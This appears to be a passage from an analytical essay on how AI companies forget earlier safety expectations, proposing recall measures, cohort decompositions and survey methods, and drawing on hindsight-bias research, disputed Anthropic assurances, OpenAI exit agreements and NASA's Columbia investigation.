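| How long did OpenAI hold back the full version of GPT-2? | About nine months | A few weeks |
| In September 2023, what did Anthropic say it would do if its safeguards fell behind its models? | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in cases that depend on competitors |
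| How did Anthropic describe the language models of September 2023? | Essentially chat interfaces | Systems that browse the web, run code and use computers |

The type of mistake matters as much as the score. Wrong answers should cluster in the last column if newcomers assume that things were always as they are now, and should be scattered if they just don't know. The test needs a "don't know" option, because people forced to guess will probably describe the present.

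The questionnaire should also include events that never happened. For example, it could ask whether OpenAI promised in 2019 to release all its later models in stages. OpenAI made no such promise, so anyone who says yes may have a memory illusion. A few questions should cover old fears that proved excessive, to identify people who assume that standards were always higher in the past.

Suppose veterans correctly answer 80% of the questions about the present, 70% of those about 2023 and 60% of those about 2019, while newcomers score 80%, 55% and 35%. The equal scores for the present suggest that newcomers are just as well informed in general, and the veterans' lower scores for 2019 show how much harder those questions are for everyone. The gaps of 15 and 25 percentage points would fit generational amnesia, particularly if the newcomers' mistakes resembled present practice. If newcomers did as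 well as veterans on all three periods, this would be good evidence that somebody had passed the knowledge on to them or they had found it themselves.

The researchers should record exactly when each person entered the field and when they joined the company. Someone who started in 2021 counts as a veteran by the usual cutoff but was not there in 2019. If knowledge depends on having been there, such people should know roughly as much about 2023 as other veterans do, but less about 2019.

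A single company may not have enough veterans to compare with newcomers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50% on one question, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group. To detect a difference between 60% and 50%, they would need nearly 400 in each. Anthropic had about 85 employees in early 2023, and some have probably left. Combining many questions into one score would help, as would including several companies and people who have moved elsewhere.

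Participants should first answer without searching the web or asking a chatbot, then try again with access to both. Someone who fails at first but quickly finds the right document is much like a new warden on a nature reserve who can look up old bird counts, but someone who never thinks to check because the wrong answer seems obvious is more likely to carry the mistake into their work.

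## Testing whether veterans remember their own views

Veterans who score well on such a questionnaire know what happened in 2019, but they may still be wrong about what they thought of it. Helen could know that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and be mistaken about whether she approved. Testing this kind of memory requires a record of each person's opinion made at the time. Psychologists have compared such records, mostly forecasts, with people's later recollections since the 1970s.

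### Forecasts of Nixon's trips

President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip. These included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme.

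The students did not know there would be a second part. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers gave them the same outcomes in a different order and asked them to repeat their original numbers. Students who couldn't remember a number were asked to give the one they would have given before the trip. The researchers waited until afterwards to ask which events had happened.

About two-thirds of the students erred mainly in the direction of hindsight bias. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The effect came mostly from events they believed had happened, where about three-quarters of students showed it. For events they believed had not happened, 57% did, which could easily be chance.

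Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to predict the typical recalled probability from the original one. These lines predict that a student who had given an outcome a 40% chance would later recall giving it about 69% if it seemed to have happened and about 32% if it did not.

For events that had happened, the bias appeared to become more common with time. After two weeks, 67% of students showed it, compared with 84% after several months, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For events that had not happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%. In its retelling, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) wrongly reported that the bias grew with time for both kinds of event.

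The study has other limits. Only about half of the students who made forecasts attended the second session, and the researchers had to post questionnaires to the rest. The instructions also mixed memory with guesswork, so nobody can tell how often students actually remembered a number. The researchers also asked some students who had made no forecasts what they would have said before the trips, and most erred in the same direction. Writing down a forecast therefore seems to have done little to keep students from misremembering it.

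Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people who try to recall an old opinion start from their current one and work backwards, but do not go far enough. By then they have also made sense of what happened, remembering the facts that explain it and forgetting or reinterpreting those that suggested a different outcome. The opinion they recall therefore tends to fall between the old one and the present one. If Helen tries to remember how she felt when she first came across an invented book, she starts from the present, when invented references are routine, and may find her old alarm hard to imagine.

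People who misremember in this way also forget that they were surprised. The students believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally given no chance had happened, but that hardly any of the outcomes they remembered calling unlikely had. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that such people learn too little from their mistakes. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen and now recalls having said 50% will prepare better for events that seem 50% likely, but will be surprised again by the next event that seems 30% likely.

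### Experts on the Soviet Union

Political experts can make larger errors than these. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in 1992 and 1993 Tetlock reminded the experts of the question and asked what they had answered. On average, they recalled a figure 31 percentage points too high. One who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. Tetlock told the story in *Superforecasting*, and the blog post *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* reproduces the passage. It does not give the number of experts.

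These people had spent their careers on such questions, and few events can have made them think harder about an old forecast. That may have made their memories worse, because they had been explaining the collapse to themselves and others ever since. They also had reputations to protect, and Tetlock could not tell from their answers whether they had honestly misremembered their forecasts or misreported them to look better.

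Some experts are more prone than others to misremembering their past views. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, summarises a book in which Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes showed less hindsight bias. If the same is true in AI, a researcher known for a single theory of where AI is heading may remember their own past opinions less accurately than a colleague who draws on several.

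Telling people about the bias does not seem to remove it. The CIA's Center describes an experiment in which researchers told participants about earlier results and asked them to compensate, but they could not. The Center thinks it may help people to ask themselves whether they would have been surprised if the opposite had happened. It also reports a small recall test on several of the agency's analysts. The results tended to support the earlier findings but were not clear-cut.

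All of these studies concern forecasts whose outcomes later became known. Many important opinions in AI are about what is acceptable, and no event will show whether Helen was right to be shocked. The explanation that people start from their present view should apply to these opinions too, but experiments on forecasts don't establish that it does.

### A measure of recall

The same method would work on people in AI. A researcher would find a dated statement, ask its author to recall the opinion without looking it up, ask what the author thinks now, and calculate:

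recall score = (recalled − original) ÷ (current − original)

A score of 0 means the person remembers the original view accurately, and 1 means that the present view has completely replaced it in memory. Suppose that in 2020 Helen answered a staff survey by rating her concern about invented answers at 8 out of 10. She now rates it at 5, and recalls having said 6. Her score is (6 − 8) ÷ (5 − 8), or 0.67. She knows that she used to worry more, but two-thirds of the change has disappeared from her memory. Other answers would give other scores:

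| Helen recalls | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | She remembers her old view |
| 6 | 0.67 | She remembers a third of the change |
| 5 | 1 | She believes she always thought as she does now |
| 9 | −0.33 | She exaggerates how much she has changed |

A score of 1 would indicate personal amnesia about an opinion. A negative score indicates a mild memory illusion, because the person remembers their opinion changing more than it did.

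The measure doesn't penalise people for changing their minds. Helen would score 0 even if her concern had fallen to 2, as long as she remembered that it had been 8.

The measure also works for forecasts if the present view is set at 100% for an event that happened and 0% for one that didn't. Tetlock's expert, who originally said 20% but recalled saying 70%, scores 50 ÷ 80, or 0.63. A typical student in the Nixon study who originally said 40% scores about 0.48 for an event that happened and about 0.2 for one that didn't. If AI researchers are similar, their memories of fears that never came true may be more reliable than their memories of predictions that did.

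The formula fails when someone's view has not changed, because it divides by zero, and it is unreliable when the view has changed only a little. If Helen had gone from 8 to 7 and recalled a 6, she would score 2, although a slip of one point on a ten-point scale could account for half of that.

Adding up the changes across a group reduces this problem. Suppose three veterans' views have changed by 3, 4 and 1 points, and their recollections have moved in the same direction by 2, 1 and 2. Their individual scores are 0.67, 0.25 and 2. The average is 0.97, which suggests nearly total amnesia, but it is that high mainly because of the third veteran, whose views barely changed. Dividing the total movement in recollections (5 points) by the total change in views (8 points) gives a score of 0.63.

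Ordinary forgetting can also look like hindsight bias. People who have forgotten their earlier answer may choose a number near the middle of the scale, and Fischhoff and Beyth found a mild pull towards the middle across all their events. Helen's present view is in the middle, so a guess of 5 would give her a score of 1. For a colleague whose concern had risen from 5 to 8, the same guess would give a perfect 0. A fair test therefore needs people whose views have moved in both directions.

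The order of the questions also matters. Fischhoff and Beyth asked about the outcomes last, because reminding people of what had happened might have strengthened the bias. Interviewers should likewise ask AI researchers to recall their old views before giving their present ones, preferably with unrelated questions in between so that they don't feel obliged to make the two answers consistent.

Most old opinions were recorded as sentences rather than numbers. To score them, the organisers could ask several people to place the original, recalled and current statements on one scale, without telling them which is which. Statements about something definite, such as whether a company should release a certain model, would work best, because the meaning of a word like "safety" may have widened since 2018. If so, a concern rated 8 then would not mean the same as one rated 8 now.

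A published statement may also differ from what its author privately thought. Suppose an engineer, mainly to support colleagues, wrote in 2019 that OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-2, and now recalls having thought the decision was silly. That memory contradicts the published statement but may accurately reflect the engineer's private opinion. Anonymous surveys and private notes are therefore better evidence than blog posts, though outsiders can rarely link them to a name.

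### People who have answered before

Surveys of AI researchers already provide some of the data the measure needs. In work published in 2022, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had answered an earlier survey about the future of AI. AI Impacts has also run its survey more than once, and anyone who took part in two rounds has given two dated answers to similar questions. These pairs show whether a person's view has changed, but not whether the person is aware of the change.

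Survey organisers could test memory by adding one question to the next round, asking returning participants to recall their last forecast before they give a new one. The organisers would need to have kept a record of who gave which answers, and should expect to lose many participants between rounds, as Fischhoff and Beyth did within months. Those who return may also remember better because they care more about the subject than those who don't.

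A survey of this kind would be more informative about the typical researcher than about the people who made a company's important promises. There are few founders and executives, and they gave many of their early assurances in conversation, so there may be no original statement to put into the formula.

### Did Anthropic say it would stay behind?

The most disputed case of this kind is whether Anthropic's founders told people in the company's early years that it would not push the frontier of what AI can do. Any such assurance would be separate from the company's written scaling policy, which set conditions for pausing but did not promise to stay behind competitors.

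Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said he had understood Anthropic to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. His original remark later disappeared from the web and survives in the accounts of people who read it. The writer Gwern Branwen reported that a long conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022 left him with the same impression. By Branwen's account, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first before catching up.

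A critic of Anthropic says a third person, former FTX executive Nishad Singh, had the same impression. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares before collapsing. The critic also says Anthropic's leaders gave this assurance to people they hoped to hire.

These accounts differ on what Anthropic was supposed to avoid. A promise not to build frontier models would have ruled out much of the research the founders said the company existed to do, while a promise not to release them first would have allowed it. Anthropic would have broken the second promise by releasing a model better than any competitor's. Claude 1 and Claude 2 did not meet that standard, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic described Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors' models when it released it in March 2024.

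Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its views on safety supports something close to Branwen's version, but it describes a practice and contains no promise never to release the best model. The company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. It also said it had to make every effort to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but warned against so much caution that careful developers only worked on systems far behind the frontier.

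Several Anthropic employees defended the company along these lines in an informal conversation that one of its critics later described. They said staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's priority in practice a couple of years earlier. When the critic pointed out that an important investor had believed otherwise, the group agreed this was odd, could not explain it, and moved on. A different employee, who joined in 2021, rejected a wider attack on the company's record, saying many of its factual claims were wrong, but did not address this one in detail.

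These memories can't be scored for accuracy, because nobody has produced a note, email or recording of what the founders said in private. Comparing each memory with what later happened still gives some guidance. Now that everyone knows Anthropic releases frontier models, hindsight bias would lead people to remember expecting this, or at least to remember that nothing had ruled it out. The employees' recollection fits that pattern, so they could be mistaken without being dishonest. The investors remember expecting the opposite of what happened, which hindsight bias would not produce.

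The investors could also be wrong for other reasons. Someone who feels misled may remember a vague reassurance as a promise. Branwen's account dates from more than a year after the conversation, when other people's similar impressions were already known, so it is only partly independent of theirs. Amodei may also have honestly described an intention that the listener took as a commitment. On the present evidence, the founders likely conveyed an intention not to release the most capable models first, but it is much less certain that they promised this.

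Emails and meeting notes from 2021 and 2022 would help most. Without them, an investigator should question the people involved separately, ask each for the words used and who else was in the room, and only then show them one another's accounts. Most current employees cannot help, since they joined after 2022 and would only be repeating what colleagues told them.

### What Zarkesh remembers and was told

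*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), written by a former employee, describes how Anthropic's strategy developed. In this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead, towards AI that improves itself, as desirable.

The letter supports the critics about the direction of the change, but it supports the employees about its nature, because Zarkesh calls the middle stage a strategy and not a promise. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, seven months after the release of Claude 3 Opus, and could not have witnessed the early debates, so the account of them is not a veteran's memory. Zarkesh does not say where it comes from. If colleagues passed it on, that would be the opposite of generational amnesia, because a later hire learned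 that the company had once doubted its course.

Zarkesh is a better witness to the period from late 2024 to the summer of 2026, and had worked at Anthropic longer than most of the staff. The letter says that over time it became disturbing how much it took for Anthropic to make a decision that risked putting it behind competitors. Zarkesh's explanation is that people who trust their own company more than its competitors have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which they can then use to justify compromises on safety.

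This part of the letter is also exposed to hindsight bias. In the roughly three months between leaving Anthropic and publishing the letter, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company and was surprised by how far this perspective shifted. Zarkesh says existing doubts grew much stronger after leaving. Someone in that position may well remember being more doubtful at the time than they were. Messages or notes from 2025 would show how strong the doubts were then, and the letter's acknowledgement that the view changed gives readers a reason to look for them.

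### Brundage's two reasons

Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, left a much better record of changing his mind. In 2019, OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm. Brundage wrote at the time that the plan had worried him at first, because the company's nonprofit status was part of its appeal as an employer. He had since changed his mind, partly because many steps had been taken to keep the company focused on its mission. Many colleagues had also already raised the same concern, which reassured him because "ultimately this is a matter of culture".

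Even this statement relies on memory, since Brundage wrote down the worry after it had eased. But not much time can have passed, and the statement records the old view, the new one and the reasons for the change. If Brundage now recalled having supported the for-profit arm from the start, the statement would contradict that memory and show that Brundage had reasons for the support when it began.

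If the reasons are written down, anyone can check whether they still hold. By late 2024, OpenAI was reportedly trying to become a different kind of for-profit company, which raised the question of which 2019 protections would survive. The second reason depended on OpenAI's staff. Four papers that Brundage co-authored in 2019 and 2020 had 29 authors from OpenAI, possibly counting some twice, and only five were still at the company when Brundage left. Someone who remembered only the conclusion, that the for-profit arm was acceptable, would have had no cause to check either reason.

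## Telling forgetting apart from other causes

Brundage came to worry less about OpenAI's for-profit arm because he found reasons to, and he wrote them down. A whole company can become less worried in the same way. Its average level of concern can also fall without anyone forgetting anything if the most worried people leave, a word in the staff survey changes meaning, or people stop saying what they think. An investigator should first work out whose concern fell.

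### Whose concern fell

Suppose a company of 100 people asked its staff in 2020 how concerned they were about models inventing facts, on a scale from 0 to 10. It asked again in 2026, when it had 400 staff. Eighty of the original 100 were still there, and their average had fallen from 8 to 7. The 20 who left had averaged 9 in 2020. The 320 newcomers averaged 5 in 2026. The company's average therefore fell from 8.2 to 5.4.

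Let r be the share of the old staff who stayed (0.8), and s their share of the new staff (0.2). Then:

change in average concern = (stayers now − stayers then) + (1 − s) × (newcomers now − stayers now) + (1 − r) × (stayers then − leavers then)

The formula works because each average equals the stayers' average plus an adjustment for everyone else. In 2020 the leavers raised the average from 8 to 8.2, and in 2026 the newcomers lowered it from 7 to 5.4.

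| Source of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers became less concerned | 7 − 8 | −1.0 |
| Newcomers are less concerned than stayers | 0.8 × (5 − 7) | −1.6 |
| Leavers had been more concerned than stayers | 0.2 × (8 − 9) | −0.2 |
| Total | 5.4 − 8.2 | −2.8 |

The idea comes from research on cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, pointed out that public opinion can change because the population changes, even if no individual changes their mind. Firebaugh used surveys from 1972 to 1988 to separate these two causes in American attitudes to the roles of men and women. Both had moved attitudes away from traditional views, but population turnover did so steadily, while the effect of people changing their minds was erratic from one survey to the next. A company should therefore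 run more than two surveys if it can, since one of them might take place when the stayers are in an unusual mood, such as just after an accident.

Firebaugh divided the change into two parts. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, use the three-part formula to divide an industry's productivity growth among firms that survive, enter and close. Other economists measure all three groups against a single reference level and get different answers. If the reference is the company's old average of 8.2, the parts in the example are −0.08 for stayers, −2.56 for newcomers and −0.16 for leavers. The total is the same, but almost none of it now comes from stayers changing their minds. When Melitz and Polanec compared methods on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, the choice of method changed the measured contribution of entry and exit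 by up to 10 percentage points of growth.

They prefer their own version because each part answers a definite question. The first part shows how much would have changed if nobody had joined or left. That is also the most useful question about a company's memory, but the answer assumes that the newcomers did not influence the stayers. If Helen relaxed because 320 new colleagues found her alarm odd, some of her change should be attributed to them.

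A company that ran its first survey anonymously cannot tell which answers came from people who later left. It can still subtract the old average from the stayers' current average, which gives −1.2 for changes of mind and departures combined, and −1.6 for newcomers. To do this, it only has to ask people in the second survey when they joined the company. No AI developer seems to have published even this breakdown.

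### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

Economists have made a similar division for skill, between workers getting rusty and workers leaving. Earlier researchers had shown that firms lose the benefit of past experience, but their data covered whole firms, so they could not tell which of the two was happening. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi, where records identify the paramedic on each run. They counted how many runs each paramedic had made since 1991, then measured how long crews took to get patients to hospital between 2001 and 2005, which was 36 minutes on average.

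Over three months, the past experience of paramedics who stayed became about 23% less valuable to the company, while the experience of those who left became about 63% less valuable. The 40-point difference is due to their leaving. Assuming that a recruit with no experience replaces a typical paramedic, David and Brachet calculate that turnover caused about 62% of the companies' forgetting and the decay of individual skill about 38%.

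They also found that a company's rates of hiring and departure did not reliably show what it had lost. Two companies can have the same turnover even if one lost a paramedic who had done hundreds of runs and the other lost one who had barely started. This supports asking which veterans have left an AI company as well as how many.

The percentages themselves should not be applied to AI. The ambulance companies forgot mainly because experienced people left, but frontier developers have kept many of their veterans while hiring thousands of others. Keeping a skill also differs from remembering an expectation. Paramedics practise by working, and each day without a trauma run made the next one about a second slower. Engineers who work with today's models get no practice at remembering what people expected of models in 2019, and getting used to today's models may make those expectations harder to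 recall.

Researchers can measure a paramedic's skill by timing the work, without asking the paramedic anything, but they have no such measure of an expectation. David and Brachet also count experience as forgotten when people still remember it but it has stopped being useful, perhaps because equipment or procedures changed. AI changes so fast that much old skill may rightly lose its value. An old promise does not go out of date in the same way, and a company can preserve it in one sentence, which it could never do with a paramedic's judgment.

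### What the numbers leave open

The division shows where a change occurred, but not why. In the example, the stayers' one-point fall would look the same whether they had forgotten their old alarm, had good reasons to drop it, or were afraid to admit to it. The newcomers might score lower because they don't know the history, or because they know it well and think their predecessors overreacted.

Newcomers not only joined later than stayers but have also spent less time in the job. If they grow more worried as they gain experience, their low score is weak evidence about their generation. Sociologists have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, date and year of birth, because any two of these determine the third. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* reports that hundreds of articles have produced little agreement on how to deal with it. Asking the newcomers again in 2030 would help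 only partly, because the world will also have changed by then.

A steady average doesn't rule out amnesia either. A recent scandal could keep average concern about invented facts at 8.2, even in a company where nobody remembers that engineers once refused to ship a product that invented facts.

### Good reasons to worry less

Justified updating means changing one's view because of evidence, while still knowing what the earlier view was. People who have updated this way can state the old view correctly and say what changed their mind. The recall measure tests whether they can state the old view. To find out whether evidence changed their mind, the investigator has to ask for their reasons and check them.

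AI researchers have had good reasons to drop some of their old fears. They formed many of these fears before anyone had built the systems, and years of use have since tested a few. The widespread abuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not happen. Anthropic decided after thirteen months that its threshold for autonomous replication had been too low. A company that kept every precaution it had ever thought of would also spend its best people's time on dangers that turned out to be small. And someone can hold the right view without knowing its history. Omar, who regards invented references as a nuisance to check for, may judge today's models better than Helen judged the models of 2020.

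Uneventful years should reassure people when a dangerous practice would probably have caused an accident by then. Suppose that in 2019 Helen thought there was a 50% chance that a certain practice was dangerous. She also thought that a dangerous practice would have an 80% chance of causing a serious accident by 2026, and a harmless one no chance. If 2026 arrives without an accident, either the practice is harmless (50%), or it is dangerous and the company has been lucky (20% of 50%, or 10%). The chance that it is dangerous is now 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. Helen should be much less worried, and an observer would be wrong to attribute her calm to amnesia.

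Now suppose the danger would appear mainly in more capable systems, so that even a dangerous practice had only a 10% chance of causing an accident by 2026. The same calculation gives 45 ÷ 95, or 47%, so seven years without an accident should hardly change her estimate. Much of the dispute about old fears in AI is about which of these cases applies. A fear about what people would do with GPT-2 resembles the first, and a fear about systems far more capable than people resembles the second. Someone who cites the years without an accident as a reason to drop the second kind of fear is reasoning as NASA's managers did about the O-rings.

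Defenders of the old expectations can reply that a sound update leaves a record of its reasons. Brundage's update and Anthropic's change to its threshold both left one. A record lets other people check whether the evidence justified the change. It should date from about the time the view changed, because people are good at finding explanations once they know how things turned out. For example, a team whose concern fell in 2021 cannot have changed its view because of a study that came out in 2024, even if it now cites that study.

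The reply is stronger against companies than against individuals. Most people change their minds through many small experiences and write nothing down, so an engineer who has no notes may still have changed their mind for good reasons. A company that published a commitment, dropped it and cannot produce an explanation written at the time has less excuse. Even a full record shows only that somebody had reasons, and staff whose shares gain value when a product ships may find weak reasons persuasive.

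### The worried leave, or never come

The formula measures selection by departure directly, as the difference between what leavers and stayers thought while they still worked together. Press reports describe many cases but don't provide rates, because journalists seldom write about worried researchers who stay or contented ones who leave for a better salary. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers who publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) summarises a BBC report on staff who had left Google DeepMind over the military use of its technology.

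Many people would also have to leave to change a company's average. About 6% of the people who signed the 2023 OpenAI staff letter had left ten months later. Even if they had all rated their concern at 10 and the stayers had averaged 8, their leaving would have lowered the group's average by only 0.12 points. Nearly half of the roughly 30 people who worked on long-term AGI safety left, and the same difference in ratings there would have lowered the average by more than 0.9 points. Departures can therefore greatly change the opinions represented on a safety team with little effect on a survey of the whole company.

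Selection by hiring is harder to see, because the people it excludes were never on the staff. Someone who thinks frontier AI is reckless may not apply to a frontier developer, or may turn down its offer. Selection can also work the other way, since some people join such companies because they fear what the technology might do. A company could ask new staff about their concerns in their first week and compare their answers with those of people who declined its offers. It should also compare staff within the same role over time. If it used to employ mostly researchers and now employs many salespeople, average concern may fall even though neither group has changed.

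Asking newcomers what staff expected in 2020 helps to separate selection from generational amnesia. Newcomers who know and are still unconcerned have not inherited a lower baseline through ignorance. If they don't know, ignorance may or may not explain their lack of concern.

An experiment could help show how much of the newcomers' lower concern comes from forgetting. The company would choose half of its newcomers at random and show them what staff wrote in 2020 and why. The other half would read something of similar length on a neutral subject, and then both halves would rate their concern. Suppose the informed half averages 6 and the others still average 5. Newcomers make up 80% of the staff, so informing all of them would raise the company's average by 0.8. That is half of the 1.6 points attributed to newcomers, and the other half must have some other cause. The result would still be somewhat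 uncertain, because people who have just read that their predecessors were alarmed may guess what answer the researchers want.

### What "safety" means

A survey about "AI safety" may appear to show a change in concern when only the meaning of the term has changed. Fearnley and Habli argue that the term has undergone concept creep, psychologists' name for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant deliberate and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It now also covers single incidents, adults at work and online messages.

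They start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. There, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and "harm" mostly means things like death, injury and severe psychological damage. In AI, "safety" has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring software, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harm, such as a low mood after too much time with a chatbot. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

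Fearnley and Habli compare definitions and quote documents to argue that the word's meaning has widened, but they do not measure the change by counting how people used the word in different years. Which meanings count as additions also depends on the starting point. Extinction is a recent addition if the starting point is safety science. But the people who argued about boxing a superintelligence in the early 2010s had extinction in mind from the beginning, so for them the additions would be bias and wellbeing.

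If the meaning of "AI safety" widens, a survey could show a loss of concern that hasn't happened or hide one that has. A veteran who rated "AI safety" at 8 in 2018 may have been thinking of catastrophe. A newcomer who rates it at 5 may be thinking mainly of chatbots that flatter people, and might rate catastrophe at 8 too. A wider meaning also gives people more to worry about, which could keep the average rating high while concern about catastrophe fades. Similarly, if a company makes its chatbot less upsetting to talk to, staff may feel that safety has improved although the risk of catastrophe has not changed.

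Questions about specific events reveal whether veterans and newcomers mean different things by "safety". For example, an investigator can describe a model inventing a source in a medical answer and ask whether the company should release a product that does this once in a hundred answers. If the two groups agree about the event but differ about "safety", the gap comes from what they mean by the word. Old surveys rarely contain such questions, but an investigator can ask veterans what they took the word to mean and, preferably, check their answers against what they wrote at the time.

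### People who remember and keep quiet

Helen might remember how alarmed she once was and still tell a visitor that nobody ever minded, perhaps to protect her job, her shares or her colleagues. To an outsider, her denial would look just like personal amnesia.

OpenAI gave its former staff strong reasons to stay silent. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Piper, as quoted by Willison, wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would break it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records that he also admitted the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling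 shares, and claimed not to have known about it.

OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of its former employees from the terms and told them it would not cancel their shares. According to a statement in Quartz, the release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

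People can stay silent after the rule that silenced them is lifted. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee recalls saying nothing in public because, although free to criticise the company, they apparently still could not mention the old agreement. The employee then wrote to OpenAI's human resources department and got permission to mention it. Others may not have asked. According to the same discussion, the terms had silenced hundreds of former employees and kept many current ones from realising it. If so, some people did not know about the terms because others kept silent, and a newcomer in 2023 could not have learned about them from former colleagues.

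A similar dispute over older contracts is under way at Google DeepMind. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that researchers want to be able to explain the possible harms of AI without fearing the consequences. Their contracts restrict criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google says it does not hold former staff to this restriction and that recruits now get different terms. The difference in terms could distort comparisons between cohorts. If newcomers may speak freely and veterans are unsure whether they can, the veterans will seem less concerned than they are, and an outsider may wrongly conclude that they have forgotten.

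Dismissals, like contracts, can make staff cautious. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material, an accusation they dispute (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports their warning that the dismissal could have a "chilling" effect on other employees. Whether or not the company was right, colleagues who saw it happen may now be more careful about what they say.

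Still, silence is far from universal. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. These employees may have the least to lose, so their openness does not show that everyone else is content.

If staff remember but stay silent, their answers under their own names will differ from those they give when nobody can identify them. They may not trust a survey's promise of anonymity, but a coin toss can protect them without that trust. Each person tosses a coin in private, then answers yes on heads and truthfully on tails, so nobody can tell whether any one yes came from the coin. Suppose the question is "Did you once think this practice unacceptable?" and 70% say yes. About 50 points come from the coin and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully,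 so the true share is about 40%. If only 15% had said yes under their own names, many people remember more than they admit. The margin of error is about twice as large with this method, so it suits a company with hundreds of staff better than a team of ten.

### A procedure for deciding

More than one cause will usually be at work, so each step removes one possible explanation and passes on what remains.

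1. Ask about a specific event or practice, in the same words for everyone. If the fall in concern disappears, the meaning of a word had changed.
2. Compare named answers with protected ones. If only the named answers show a fall, people are keeping quiet.
3. Divide the remaining fall among stayers, newcomers and leavers. Count the leavers' part as selection.
4. Ask stayers what they used to think, and check their answers against documents. Those who wrongly believe they always thought as they do now fit personal amnesia.
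5. Ask the stayers who remember correctly what changed their minds. A reason that dates from the time of the change points to justified updating. If they have none and simply got used to the practice, that is closer to the normalization of deviance.
6. Ask newcomers what the staff used to expect. If they assume it was what people expect now, they fit generational amnesia, and showing half of them the old documents will indicate how much it matters. If they know the history and disagree with it, look at how the company hires and at the evidence they cite.
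7. Judge separately whether the old concern was right. People can forget a mistaken fear, and they can remember a sound one and still ignore it.

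## Keeping earlier expectations in view

A company can choose the right remedy once it knows who has forgotten the earlier expectations and who never knew them. Omar never knew what his colleagues expected in 2020, so somebody has to tell him. Helen knew but forgot, and she will probably trust her own memory over anyone else's, so she needs to see what she wrote at the time. Both remedies depend on records, but an organisation can keep excellent records and still repeat its mistakes.

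### NASA after *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to tolerate it, much as it had tolerated the eroded O-rings on *Challenger*.

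NASA had the lessons of *Challenger* in writing. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, reported in June 1986 that the agency's safety system had been "silent" while the danger grew. It recommended a safety office with direct authority across the whole agency, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up an office the next month but did not give it that authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what later reviewers found:

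| Year | Reviewer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | General Accounting Office | Safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw |
| 1996 | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | A new contract that moved much of the shuttle work to one company had not created unacceptable risks |
| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | The programme was using past success to justify more risk, and its safety staff were not independent enough |
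| 2002 | Space Shuttle Competitive Source Task Force | No truly independent safety group had the power to halt a critical part of a mission |

Reviewers described the problem again in 1990, 1999 and 2002, so nobody at NASA had to remember the 1986 Challenger accident to know about it. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour "had returned to NASA" by the eve of the 2003 accident.

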